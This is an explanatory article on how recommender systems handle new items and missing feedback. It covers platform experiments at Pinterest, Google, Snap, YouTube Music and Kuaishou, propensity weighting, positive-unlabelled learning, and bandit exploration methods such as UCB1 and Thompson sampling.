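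The ranking models tended to predict too little engagement for new items and too much for old ones. Past engagement predicts future engagement so well that a model can come to depend on it, and a new item has none. The engineers randomly hid some of the engagement data during training, which made the models rely more on content. Hiding each type of data independently worked better than hiding all of it at once.

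New items also lacked other data. Pinterest describes each image with lists of numbers, which take so much computation that they aren't ready as soon as someone uploads it. Replacing the missing numbers with a default value penalised new items, so the engineers instead drew each one at random from a normal distribution fitted to that number's values across the catalogue. Using a default value was much like counting silence as a "no", except that the missing data described the item, not people's responses to it.

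Low predictions then led to data starvation, leaving the next model with fewer examples of new items to learn from. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that simply repeating the few available examples, or reweighting them, wasn't enough. They added a bonus to the scores of items with few showings:

α / √(1 + β × showings)

Here α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how quickly it fades. If β were 0.01, for example, the bonus would halve after 300 showings and fall to a tenth after 9,900. On Search, the bonus also depends on relevance, so that an irrelevant image doesn't rise just because few people have seen it.

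An item leaves the exploration pool when it has enough positive responses, or when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is below a threshold. The second condition is much less strict than the greedy rule. After 20 showings without a like, item A's estimated like rate is zero, but a 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 14%.

### Measuring the value of new items

Pinterest measures what new items contribute by running a long-term holdout, an experiment in which one group of users sees only items that existed before it began, while another group also sees newer ones. A larger catalogue would itself be an advantage, so the system randomly removes as many items from the second group's catalogue as were added. If the site had 1,000 old items and gained 100 new ones, the first group's catalogue would contain the 1,000 old items and the second group's would contain a random 1,000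 of the 1,100.

In 2025, new items added 24% more to the number of successful sessions in North America than they had in 2024, and 49% more in other countries. These percentages describe growth in the gap between the groups, so if new items had raised successful sessions by 2% in 2024, a 24% increase would bring that to about 2.5%. The holdout measures the value of new items, not of the system that promotes them, so better uploads could also have widened the gap.

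Pinterest's work contributed to a 350% increase in showings of new content. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of items that collected enough positive responses within 28 days for reliable predictions rose by 41%, and the number of content providers whose share of engagement passed a certain threshold rose by 99%. The last two figures compare one year with another, not users with and without the changes, so other factors may explain some of the growth.

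Long-running A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system, give better evidence. Compared with users who didn't get the changes, positive engagement with little-seen items was 37% higher on the home feed, 27% higher on Related Pins and 13% higher on Search. Gudmundsson and colleagues also add up the gains from individual launches on Related Pins:

| Change | Engagement with all new items | Engagement with little-seen items |
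|---|---|---|
| Separate pool of new items to explore | +7.75% | +16.92% |
| Retrieval through links between images and boards | +3.91% | +3.71% |
| Better input data for retrieval | +2.48% | +3.97% |
| Better input data for ranking | +5.57% | +18.52% |
| New retrieval model design | +5.95% | +5.52% |
| New ranking model design | +8.63% | +6.57% |
| Bonus for few showings | +2.95% | +3.12% |
| More complex bonus, compared with the simple one | +5.83% | +5.32% |

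Better input data for ranking helped little-seen items about six times as much as the simple bonus did. This suggests that poor predictions caused much of the problem and that exploration alone wouldn't have solved it. But that row combines several changes, including better image descriptions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding engagement data or replacing default values. The gains also depend on launch order, because ranking new items better does little until retrieval finds them.

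### Google's split-corpus experiments

An ordinary A/B test can't fully measure how exploration affects items, because both groups of users share one catalogue. If exploration helps a video find an audience in one group, the video may then do well in the other group too. Google, which owns YouTube, uses a design that splits both users and items, so each group of users sees only the items assigned to it. Researchers often assign all of a creator's items to the same group.

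*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this design on a short-video platform with billions of users. One group's system reserved slots for new and little-seen videos, and the other group's did not. Once a video had enough positive responses, it lost access to the reserved slots and had to compete in the ordinary system. The researchers counted only the responses it received after that.

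In the group with reserved slots, 119% more videos passed 100 positive responses within a week, and 59% more passed 1,000. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000 rose by 48%, and the number that passed 10 million by 54%. The ordinary system had evidently been missing videos that could attract large audiences. But some of the growth occurred because creators in the group began to produce more successful videos. Early exposure can also make a video popular partly because popular videos are shown more often.

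A less intrusive method produced smaller gains. It added random variation to ranking scores, with more for videos whose appeal the model predicted with less certainty, which tended to be new or unpopular. The number of videos that passed 100 positive responses within a week rose by 5.3%. In a separate six-week test, the method also increased the number of satisfied daily users.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, reserved a single slot for new and little-seen content in a one-month experiment. The number of items shown more than 1,000 times a day rose by 7.2%, and users spent 5.5% more time on content from small creators. Total time on the platform fell by only 0.12%. Creators also uploaded more, and this effect grew during the month.

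The study also tested how much the use of items' history held back new content. Removing item identifiers and popularity data from the model that proposed items for the slot increased the number of items shown more than 1,000 times a day by 3.3%, and users spent 2.6% more time on new content. Compared with a model that relied on descriptions of the content, a model that learned from users' reactions within a couple of hours got more positive responses to new content, but 1.8% fewer items reached 1,000 daily showings.

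Early reactions can also mislead if an item's first viewers are the wrong people for it. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, tested a filter that withholds a new video from any viewer whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. If a video's estimated satisfaction rate were 20% with a standard deviation of 2%, the filter would withhold it from anyone with a predicted chance below 16%. The platform used 20% fewer showings for exploration, yet the number of videos it could recommend grew by 10%.

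In *SocRipple*, Meta researchers Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni (2025) describe a system that shows a new video first to the creator's social connections and then to people similar to those who engaged with it. The system increased the distribution of new videos by 36% without lowering their engagement rate.

Su and colleagues also tested whether a larger catalogue benefits users. For four weeks, they hid a random part of the catalogue from each person in the test groups. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time and was larger when more of the catalogue was hidden. This supports their argument that exploration benefits users by adding to the catalogue, though they acknowledge that adding videos may help less than removing them hurts.

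### The cost of splitting the catalogue

Dividing a catalogue between groups also makes the service worse for the people in the experiment. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *The Price of Isolation*. Two groups, each with 10% of viewers, used the same recommendation system, but one could see new content from 70% of creators and the other from 10%. In the group with fewer creators, viewing time for new content was 12.3% lower and people watched 19.0% fewer stories to the end. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower.

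Shen and colleagues explain this with a model in which a viewer's experience depends on the best match available. Fewer candidates make an outstanding match less likely. If outstanding matches are rare but can be much better than ordinary ones, the loss from keeping a share p of the catalogue is about

1 − p<sup>1/α</sup>

where a larger α means that the best matches stand out less. Going from 70% of creators to 10% leaves one-seventh of the catalogue, and an α of about 15 reproduces the loss in viewing time. With the same α, the formula predicts that hiding 10% of the full catalogue would reduce viewing time by 0.7%. In a separate experiment, the measured reduction was 1.2%, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. But for the group with 2% of creators, the formula predicts a loss of only 21%.

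If the formula is right, a larger platform wouldn't avoid the loss in viewing time, because the formula doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue. Keeping that loss below 5% would require putting 47% of users and creators in each group, so one experiment would occupy almost the entire platform. Google has used groups as small as 5%.

The loss affects both groups in a split-corpus experiment, so most of it should cancel out when researchers compare them. However, the measured benefit of exploration may differ from its benefit with a full catalogue. Pinterest decided against the design partly for this reason. Its engineers also found it too expensive to split every type of content across three services, and they worried that the smaller catalogue would hurt users and limit how many experiments they could run at once.

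### Six remedies on YouTube Music

*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared six remedies on the YouTube Music homepage. Each test ran for two weeks and reached millions of daily visitors. The table shows the changes in engagement. It includes a version that estimated the model's uncertainty but didn't use the estimates to choose music. "No clear change" means the result wasn't statistically significant.

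| Change to the system | Releases up to a day old | Releases up to a week old | Music new to the listener | Whole homepage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of recent releases | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | −0.28% |
| Mix releases of different ages | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Give recent data more weight in training | No clear change | No clear change | +0.91% | No clear change |
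| Correct for position on the page | No clear change | −3.39% | +4.70% | No clear change |
| Estimate uncertainty but don't use it | +5.32% | +1.87% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Raise the scores of uncertain items | +7.75% | +3.30% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.33% | No clear change | −1.46% | −0.40% |

Raising the scores of recent releases sharply increased how often they were shown, but showings returned to normal within a few days. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that other parts of the system reacted to the extra showings that drew no clicks. The homepage demotes items that it has shown too often, and the ranking model retrains on the new data. This is unusually direct evidence of a deployed system counting a lack of clicks against new items. It doesn't establish that the system was wrong to do so, because listeners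 may not have wanted those releases.

Raising the scores of uncertain items had the largest effect on new releases, but exploration may account for only a small part of that effect. Training the model to estimate its uncertainty, without raising any scores, produced a gain of 5.32%, and the margins of error of the two results overlap. Ranganathan and colleagues can't fully explain this, but the extra task may have improved what the model learned about music in general.

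Correcting for position bias helped listeners find unfamiliar music but reduced engagement with releases from the past week. Ranganathan and colleagues suggest that new releases by popular artists had benefited from that bias. A system can therefore become less biased towards popular items without getting better at recommending new ones.

### Two simulated years

Experiments on real users are usually too short to show what happens over years of retraining. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm users. Each simulated person chose a recommended item with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently. The recommender retrained every month.

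The researchers measured the concentration of demand with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all the demand. They tested eight recommenders on the Amazon data. With one of them, the coefficient ended at 0.71 when people ignored recommendations and 0.95 when people always followed them. Another, which suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen, changed the coefficient only modestly. On the Last.fm data, recommendations had much less effect on concentration.

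Each simulated person's choices also became less varied over the two years, whichever recommender they used. But this happened even when they never followed recommendations, so the feedback loop can't be the only cause. When choosing independently, the simulated people drew 80% of their options from popular items and their own past choices, which would narrow their habits too.

### Does any study isolate the effect of silence?

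A new item may do badly because the system wrongly treats missing feedback as negative, because the system has too little data, because the item appears in a poor position, or because people don't like it. None of the platform experiments described here isolates the first cause. To do that, an experiment would have to change only how the model labels missing feedback and train both versions on responses to the same showings.

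Su and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of data starvation. They collected separate data from two groups of users, one with a system that explored and one without. They trained a model on each set of data and used both models in the same system, which didn't explore. The model trained on data from exploration made more certain predictions, and its advantage in user satisfaction grew over three months. Since only the training data differed, this is good evidence that a lack of exploration had made the other model worse.

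*Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* comes closer to testing how a system interprets responses. In a five-day test in January 2025, correcting unreliable training labels for new videos increased viewing and actions such as likes. The test doesn't isolate the effect of reinterpreting silence, because the unreliable labels also included misleading positive responses and the corrected model showed people different videos.

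The evidence on position and quality is less direct. Correcting for position didn't help new releases on YouTube Music, so position probably wasn't the main obstacle there. De Pasquale and colleagues note that even perfect predictions would leave items competing for a few prominent places and limited attention. Poor quality can't explain all the missed videos in Google's experiments, because many more of them attracted large audiences once they were shown to users.

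Many of the systems that help new items still treat missing feedback as negative. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (Truong, Trenkle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the streaming service Tubi that scores new titles from their descriptions alone, so a new title's lack of viewers doesn't directly lower its score. But the model is trained using titles that people didn't watch as negative examples. Google's filter for finding the right viewers divides satisfied responses by showings, so a showing that gets no response also lowers the result.

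These systems helped new items without determining what missing feedback meant. Su and colleagues used user surveys in their measure of satisfaction, but they used that measure to compare whole groups of users and did not check how many of the viewers who gave a video no feedback had enjoyed it.

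## Can the record be corrected after the fact?

A service can correct its record to account for people who never saw an item and satisfied people who never responded, if it knows how common each group was. It can't do this for an item it showed to nobody. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each recorded response by its propensity, the probability that the system would record it. Survey researchers do the same when some groups seldom reply. If only one in ten young people returns a questionnaire, the researchers count each young person's reply ten times.

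### From 0.2% to 50%

Suppose the video service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 see item A and two press "like".

| Calculation | Result | What it estimates | What the service needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1,000 | 0.2% | Users who pressed "like" | The number of likes |
| 0.2% / 10% | 2% | Users who would press "like" if they saw A | The share of users who saw A |
| 2% / 4% | 50% | Users who would be satisfied if they saw A | The share of satisfied viewers who press "like" |

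The 10% can come from a log of which videos were shown, but it would be too high if the log included videos nobody scrolled to. The 4% has to come from another source, such as a survey.

The first division also assumes that the 100 people who saw A have the same tastes as the 900 who didn't, but the recommender chose who saw it. Suppose A is a jazz video and half the users are jazz fans. The service shows it to 18% of the fans and 2% of the others. Among those who see it, 3% of the fans and 1% of the others press "like". The like rate would average 2.8% among the 100 viewers, but 2% if everybody saw the video. Weighting fixes this by using a different propensity for each group. A fan's like counts 1/0.18, or about 5.6, times, and anybody else's counts 1/0.02, or 50, times.

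Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, build the correction into training. If θ is the probability that a user saw an item, and Y is 1 for a like and 0 for a blank, the loss for that pair is

(Y/θ) × (loss for a "yes") + (1 − Y/θ) × (loss for a "no")

With θ = 0.1, a like counts as ten "yes" labels and minus nine "no" labels. The minus nine cancels the "no" labels from people who left a blank but would have pressed "like" if they had seen the item. Item A's two likes contribute 20 "yes" labels and −18 "no" labels, and its 998 blanks contribute 998 "no" labels. The totals are 20 "yes" labels and 980 "no" labels, so 2% of the labels are "yes".

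Saito and colleagues assume that everyone who sees a relevant item clicks on it, so their correction yields only 2%. To get 50%, the service would have to include the response rate in θ, making it 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. Each like would then count as 250 "yes" labels.

### When a few likes count for too much

The corrected figure is right on average but can be far off in any one case. With 100 showings, each like adds 25 percentage points to A's estimated satisfaction. There is about a 13% chance that A gets no likes and an estimate of 0%, and a 5% chance that it gets at least five and an impossible estimate of 125% or more. The service would need about 4,900 showings to reduce the standard error to five percentage points.

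If only one of the 1,000 users saw A, a like from that person would count as 1,000 likes in the first division. The estimated like rate would be 100% if they pressed the button and 0% if they didn't. These estimates average out to the correct 2%, but neither is useful.

Designers therefore often limit the weights, a practice called clipping. Saito and colleagues set a minimum propensity and use it in place of anything lower. With a minimum of 1%, the single like would count 100 times instead of 1,000, but A's estimated like rate would then average 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. Clipping makes estimates steadier but brings back some of the original error for the items that people have seen least.

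If nobody saw A, there are no likes to reweight. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that when a system never shows some options, learning from its reweighted records can lead to a bad choice even with unlimited data. In the paper's example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and one rule for choosing options would earn −0.1 on average while another would earn −0.7. Suppose 60% of the second rule's choices are options that the old system never showed, each of which would earn −1. Those choices account for −0.6 of the second rule's average, but the records contain only the remaining −0.1, so the two rules look equally good.

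In effect, the method gives every unshown option a reward of zero, which in that example is the best possible reward. A video service that scores a like as 1 and silence as 0 would make the opposite mistake, treating an unshown video as one that everybody had ignored.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle the problem. A system can exclude the options it never showed, limit how often a new rule may choose them, or predict their rewards from those of other options. Limiting the new rule worked particularly well in their tests. But if the service dropped a video by mistake, excluding it makes the mistake permanent, and limiting the new rule makes the mistake hard to reverse. Predicting rewards could bring the video back if the predictions are good.

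Weighting works best on records from a system that makes some of its choices at random. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) suggests a small amount of random exposure for this reason. A purely greedy service produces the least suitable records, because every item except the one it currently ranks highest has no chance of being shown.

### Estimating who saw what

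Many datasets don't include a log of what was shown to users. The ebook records in *Retrievable but Unencountered* are an example, so a library can't correct them by dividing by exposure.

Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, estimate exposure and taste together. Their model starts with a probability μ that a user has come across an item, which is usually higher for popular items. If the user didn't click, the model updates this probability to

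μf / (μf + 1 − μ)

where f measures how well a missing click fits the user's predicted taste. Specifically, f is the height at zero of a normal curve centred on the predicted score.

Suppose μ is 0.5 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the predicted score is 0, f is about 1 and the probability of exposure stays at about 50%. If the predicted score is 1, f is 0.044 and the probability falls to 4%. The model weights each blank by this probability, so a missing click on something the user would probably enjoy hardly counts as a "no". It alternates between estimating exposure and estimating taste until its recommendations stop improving.

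In one dataset, a listener had played only songs by Radiohead and Interpol. The model gave little weight to this person's blanks for other songs by those bands, and some of those blanks were plays the researchers had hidden from the training data. Knowing more about exposure can help further. For instance, a New Yorker not visiting a restaurant in New York is better evidence of their taste than not visiting one in Las Vegas.

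The gains over Hu and colleagues' method, which gives all blanks the same weight, were small. The share of hidden items among the top 20 recommendations rose from 19.5% to 20.1% for songs and from 12.8% to 13.9% for bookmarked research papers, but fell from 12.2% to 11.8% for places people had visited. Like other offline tests, these couldn't credit a model for recommending items that people would have liked but that weren't in the record.

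This approach is also partly circular. If the model wrongly predicts that somebody will like an item, it attributes their silence to a lack of exposure and learns little from it. If it wrongly predicts that they will dislike the item, it gives their silence more weight, which reinforces the mistake.

In their main test, Saito and colleagues estimated exposure more simply, as the square root of an item's clicks divided by the most popular item's clicks. If the top song has 10,000 clicks and another has 100, the second has an estimated exposure of √0.01, or 10%, and each of its clicks counts ten times. But a song that everybody heard and few people liked would get the same estimate. A new song with no clicks would get an exposure of zero. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that estimates of this kind are still widely used, and that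 they can't easily distinguish items that few people like from items that too few people have seen. Researchers continue to look for alternatives, such as the time-based estimates in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026).

Saito and colleagues tested this rough estimate on the LaunchCast data, in which people had rated songs picked at random. On a measure that rewards placing liked songs near the top of a list of five, their method scored 20.4% higher than Liang and colleagues' model. For the less popular half of the songs, it scored 11.8% higher than the best alternative. But when each list contained only one of these less popular songs, Liang and colleagues' model did better. Saito and colleagues suspect this was because their estimate assumed that every user was equally likely to have come across a given song.

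In simulations where the true exposure probabilities were known, the corrected model always beat the uncorrected one. Its advantage was small when exposure was very uneven, because a few heavily weighted clicks made the results erratic.

### Treating blanks as unlabelled

Even with a perfect log of showings, the second division, by the response rate, is still needed. Research on positive and unlabelled data handles this problem by treating a blank as an unknown answer. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, developed an influential method for a database of proteins. The database didn't record which proteins had no place in it, so a missing protein might be one that nobody had added yet.

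Their method first trains an ordinary model to predict g, the probability that a case has a positive label. If every true positive has the same chance c of getting a label, the probability that a case is truly positive is g/c. For item A, this is the second division, 2%/4% = 50%.

The result also gives a weight for each blank. An unlabelled case counts partly as a positive, with weight

[(1 − c)/c] × [g/(1 − g)]

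and the rest of it counts as a negative. The weight is the earlier formula for the share of silent viewers who were satisfied, rewritten in terms of the like rate, and it again gives 49% for A.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the model's predictions for labelled positives that it didn't see in training. In a simulation with a true c of 0.2, this gave 0.193 from only 20 such cases. The method works if a good model could identify the labelled cases as positive with certainty, but nobody can be certain in advance that a particular viewer will enjoy A. A model that knows only which video a person is watching predicts a 2% chance of a like for every viewer of A, including those who pressed the button. The method would estimate c at 2% instead of 4%, which would imply that all of A's viewers were satisfied.

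The assumption that c is the same for every positive case is also often false. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that the labelled cases may be the most obvious ones or the easiest to obtain. Item C, whose creator asks for likes, has a response rate of 10%. Dividing its 4% like rate by A's 4% response rate would give a satisfaction rate of 100%, when the true rate is 40%.

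Correcting with a constant c matters only if the service needs to know how many people are satisfied. It wouldn't change the ranking of the videos, so it can't fix a ranking that unequal response rates have distorted. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* proposes a weaker assumption, under which the chance of a label can depend on a case's known characteristics. The service could then use 10% for C and 4% for A, but it would have to find out those rates.

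### Asking the people who said nothing

A survey can supply the missing response rate. If half of A's viewers say they were satisfied and 2% of all its viewers press "like", the response rate is 4%. The survey already gives A's satisfaction rate, but the service can estimate satisfaction with similar videos it hasn't surveyed by dividing their "like" rates by 4%.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that ask randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Meta had previously inferred interests with rules of thumb, and the surveys showed that only 48.3% of the resulting matches were correct. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In tests with over ten million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking system increased high survey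 ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.8%.

Missing responses also affect surveys. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, found that people answered only about 2% of satisfaction surveys, and answered more often where satisfaction was higher. The researchers used propensity weighting here too. One part of their model predicts whether a person will answer, and another predicts satisfaction, giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. To keep a few answers from dominating, they limited the weights to a range set by the middle half of the predicted response rates. In a live test, the system reduced signs of dissatisfaction, especially among people who rarely answered surveys. *USM* (2024) describes a similar correction for surveys about inappropriate videos.

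Weighting the answers works if the model's data about people and videos explain who answers. Suppose satisfied and dissatisfied viewers look identical to the model, but 4% of the satisfied ones answer and only 1% of the dissatisfied ones do. If the two groups are equally large, 80% of the answers will come from satisfied viewers. The model would give every answer the same weight, so the estimate would stay at 80% instead of the correct 50%.

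### Borrowing labels from similar videos

Weighting helps little when a new video has hardly any likes. The video company Kuaishou instead uses what it knows about established videos to correct the labels on new ones. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* describes the method, called DIF.

New videos on Kuaishou are more likely to appear where people overlook them. In a sample of a million sessions, their share of the last three positions was 28.3% higher than their share of the first three. New videos were also more common among videos with the highest clickbait scores than among videos with the lowest, so some of their views are probably misleading as well. These figures suggest that new videos have more wrong labels, but they don't measure how many.

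DIF uses a numerical description of the new video's images, sound and text to find the established videos with the closest descriptions. The recommender predicts whether the user would be interested in each of these videos. The borrowed label is the average of those predictions, with closer matches weighted more heavily. The offline tests used five matches.

The training label is then a mixture of the two:

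w × borrowed label + (1 − w) × recorded label, where w = t/(1 + t)

The quantity t measures how doubtful the recorded label is and is the product of two factors. The first is large when the recorded label contradicts the recommender's prediction for the new video. The second, e<sup>−αg</sup>, starts at 1 and shrinks as g, the video's number of interactions, grows. Since DIF keeps t below 1, the borrowed label always has less than half the weight.

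Suppose a user doesn't respond to a new video, the recommender had predicted a 50% chance of interest, and the borrowed label is 0.6. If α is set so that the second factor halves with every 1,000 interactions, the correction fades like this:

| Interactions so far | Weight of the borrowed label | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 8% | 0.05 |

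DIF corrects silence least when the recommender already underrates the video. If it had predicted only a 5% chance of interest, silence would match the prediction, and the borrowed label would get a weight of about 5% even at the start. The training label would be 0.03, almost a full "no". A like would contradict the prediction, so DIF would give the borrowed label nearly its maximum weight and lower the like from 1 to about 0.8.

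The researchers tested DIF offline with three recommenders on two sets of Amazon data and one from TikTok. They treated the fifth of items with the fewest interactions as cold. These are the results for one of the recommenders, LightGCN, given as the average share of a user's hidden items that appeared in the top 20:

| Dataset | Cold items, without DIF | Cold items, with DIF | Other items, without DIF | Other items, with DIF |
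|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon sports | 0.19% | 0.33% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Amazon baby | 0.14% | 0.30% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| TikTok | 0.11% | 0.52% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

DIF found more of the hidden cold items than three competing methods did with every recommender and dataset tested. The relative gains were large, but the system still missed more than 99% of the hidden cold items. The cold items in this test were unpopular but not necessarily new. Fading proved essential, since on the TikTok data DIF without it did no better on cold items than the uncorrected recommender.

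In the five-day live test mentioned earlier, watch time and likes for new videos both rose by 2.9%, follows by 2.8%, comments by 2.4% and shares by 0.9%, while the number of very short views fell by 2.0%. Kuaishou has since adopted the method.

### Videos with no close match

DIF depends on people reacting to a new video much as they react to established videos with similar content. The paper proves that the error of the borrowed label is at most about

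L(k/N)<sup>a/d</sup> + σ/√k

Here k is the number of matches, N is the number of established videos, and d is the number of values in a video's description. L and a (where a is below 1) describe how sharply people's interest can change between similar videos. σ is the random error in the predictions. The first term covers differences between the new video and its matches, and the second covers random error, which averages out over more matches.

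The researchers conclude that the borrowed labels will be accurate if there are enough established videos. But the first term shrinks very slowly when descriptions are long. The shortest descriptions in the offline tests had 128 values (d = 128), and at that length, having a thousand times as many established videos would reduce the term by only about 5%. The proof also assumes that established videos cover every kind of content, so it doesn't apply to a video unlike anything before it.

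Kuaishou's matches usually have similarity scores above 0.9, so most new videos do resemble older ones. When one doesn't, five poor matches have as much combined influence on its training label as five good ones would, because DIF weights matches relative to one another and the weights always add up to 1. If the first video in a new genre most resembles videos that bore the people who would like it, the borrowed labels will be low, and those people's missing feedback will still be treated as negative.

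A video like this should gain the least from DIF, and could do worse with it if the borrowed labels pull down its early likes. The paper doesn't report results by how unusual a video is, so the size of the difference is unknown. Close matches can mislead too, since a dull copy of a popular video may have nearly the same description as the original.

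## How much should a system explore what it knows little about?

How much a system should explore depends on how common good new items are and how long it can keep showing them. Suppose the video service gives every new video 300 showings in a slot that would otherwise go to item B. If nobody likes a new video, the service loses the three likes B would have earned. If the video is as good as item A, it will then earn one more like than B per 100 showings, or 10,000 more over the next million. The trials therefore gain more likes than they lose if at least one new video in about 3,300 is as good as A. If the slot had only 5,000 showings left, perhaps because its videos soon go out of date, the gain would be 50 likes, and at least one new video in about 17 would have to be that good.

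### Fixed quotas and random picks

The simplest method shows every item a fixed number of times and then always shows the one with the best average. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this explore-first. Until an item has used up its quota, bad luck can't remove it. If A's first 20 showings bring no likes, a 500-showing quota still guarantees it 480 more, and there is only about a 4% chance that its average will end up below B's.

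Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that equal quotas are wasteful. Some items would find an audience without a trial, some won't find one after any trial, and some promising items need slightly more showings than the quota allows. Their system at Google predicts how likely an item is to become "discoverable" after a given number of showings and sets its quota accordingly, up to a maximum. Items with poor prospects still get some showings in case the model is wrong. But an item counts as "discoverable" only if the main recommender goes on to recommend it a minimum number of times, so if that recommender wrongly ignores a certain kind of video, the model will learn that such videos have poor prospects.

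Another simple method, epsilon-greedy, follows the greedy rule most of the time but picks an item at random with a small probability ε. If ε is 5% and the catalogue has 1,000 videos, A gets about 50 random showings for every million the service makes. After its 20 showings without a like, A has an 80% chance of getting one in the next 79, which would lift its estimate above B's 1%. The service would have to make about 1.6 million showings in total for A to get those 79. The method never stops showing A, but it gives just as many random showings to each video that has already failed to get a like thousands of times.

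Neither method adjusts its exploration to what it has found so far. The textbook proves that the regret of both over T rounds grows at most roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>, while methods that do adjust can keep it to roughly √T. For a million rounds, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Upper confidence bounds

One way to adjust is to judge each item by how good it could plausibly be. The algorithm UCB1 calculates an upper confidence bound for every arm and chooses the arm with the highest:

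average reward + √(2 log T / n)

Here n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. An arm can be chosen because its average is high or because the algorithm has rarely tried it.

For a slot with a million showings, A's bound after 20 silent showings is 0 + 1.18, or 118%. No like rate can be that high, but the algorithm only compares the bounds. B's bound is 1% + 5.3% = 6.3%, so the service shows A. A's bound would fall below B's only after about 7,060 silent showings in a row. With a true like rate of 2%, A would normally get about 140 likes in that many showings.

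A video that nobody likes would also get about 7,060 showings, which would lose the system about 70 likes. UCB1 gives it so many showings because the algorithm's bonus has to work for any rewards between 0 and 1, including rewards that vary much more than ones that are nearly always 0. A bound designed for rare events is tighter. The 95% upper bound mentioned earlier is 14% for A after 20 silent showings and drops below 1% after 299 silent showings.

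A bound with a fixed confidence level can still exclude a good item permanently. The original version of UCB1 avoids this by using the logarithm of the number of rounds so far in place of log T. An item's bonus then grows slowly while the service isn't showing it, until the service tries the item again.

These bonuses depend only on how often the service has shown an item. The more complex bonus that Pinterest tested also takes account of what the item is like. Gudmundsson and colleagues calculate it as

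α√(φ<sup>T</sup>Σφ)

where φ is the list of numbers that the ranking model uses to describe an item in its context, α sets the amount of exploration, and Σ is a matrix that records how uncertain the model is about different kinds of cases. An image that resembles thousands of familiar ones gets a small bonus even if nobody has seen it, while an unusual image gets a larger one.

### Thompson sampling

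Thompson sampling explores by drawing random numbers. For each item, the service keeps a probability distribution over its possible like rates, usually a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as α + β grows. A common starting point is Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every like rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The update after each showing is:

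- a like adds 1 to α
- silence adds 1 to β

To choose a video, the service draws one number from each video's distribution and shows the video with the highest draw. The chance that it shows a video therefore equals the probability, given the service's data and prior, that the video is the best.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy, which explores by choosing options at random. In its example, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. Thompson sampling would choose the first about 82% of the time, the second about 0% and the third about 18%. Epsilon-greedy would give the second and third equal shares of its random tries, although the second has almost no chance of being the best.

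After 20 silent showings, A's distribution is Beta(1, 21). B's, after 100 likes in 10,000 showings, is Beta(101, 9901), which is concentrated around 1%. The tutorial suggests choosing a more realistic prior from experience with similar items, such as Beta(1, 100) for advertisements whose click rates are rarely above 5%. The table gives the chance that the service shows A next under each prior, if B is the only alternative:

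| Silent showings of A so far | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 100) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 36% |
| 20 | 81% | 30% |
| 100 | 36% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 2% |

The last column shows the effect of the random draws. With a Beta(1, 100) prior and 20 silences, A's mean is 1/121, or 0.83%. A greedy rule that compared means would choose B every time, but Thompson sampling still picks A 30% of the time. A is also very unlikely to reach the last row, because it has only a 0.2% chance of getting no likes in 300 showings.

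Discounting or dropping old data can also give an item another chance. If people's tastes change, old silences become poor evidence, so the tutorial describes ways to do both. A service that used only the last seven days of data would drop A's 20 silences after a week and return its estimate for A to the prior.

### The price of an optimistic start

The uniform prior gives a new item an expected success rate of 50%. When real rates are a few per cent, the system starts by favouring almost every new item over established ones. The error is small if the service updates its estimates after every showing, because the first few dozen showings without a response correct most of it. However, large systems often update only every few hours. Until the first update, the system keeps choosing the new item over B 99% of the time, however many viewers ignore it.

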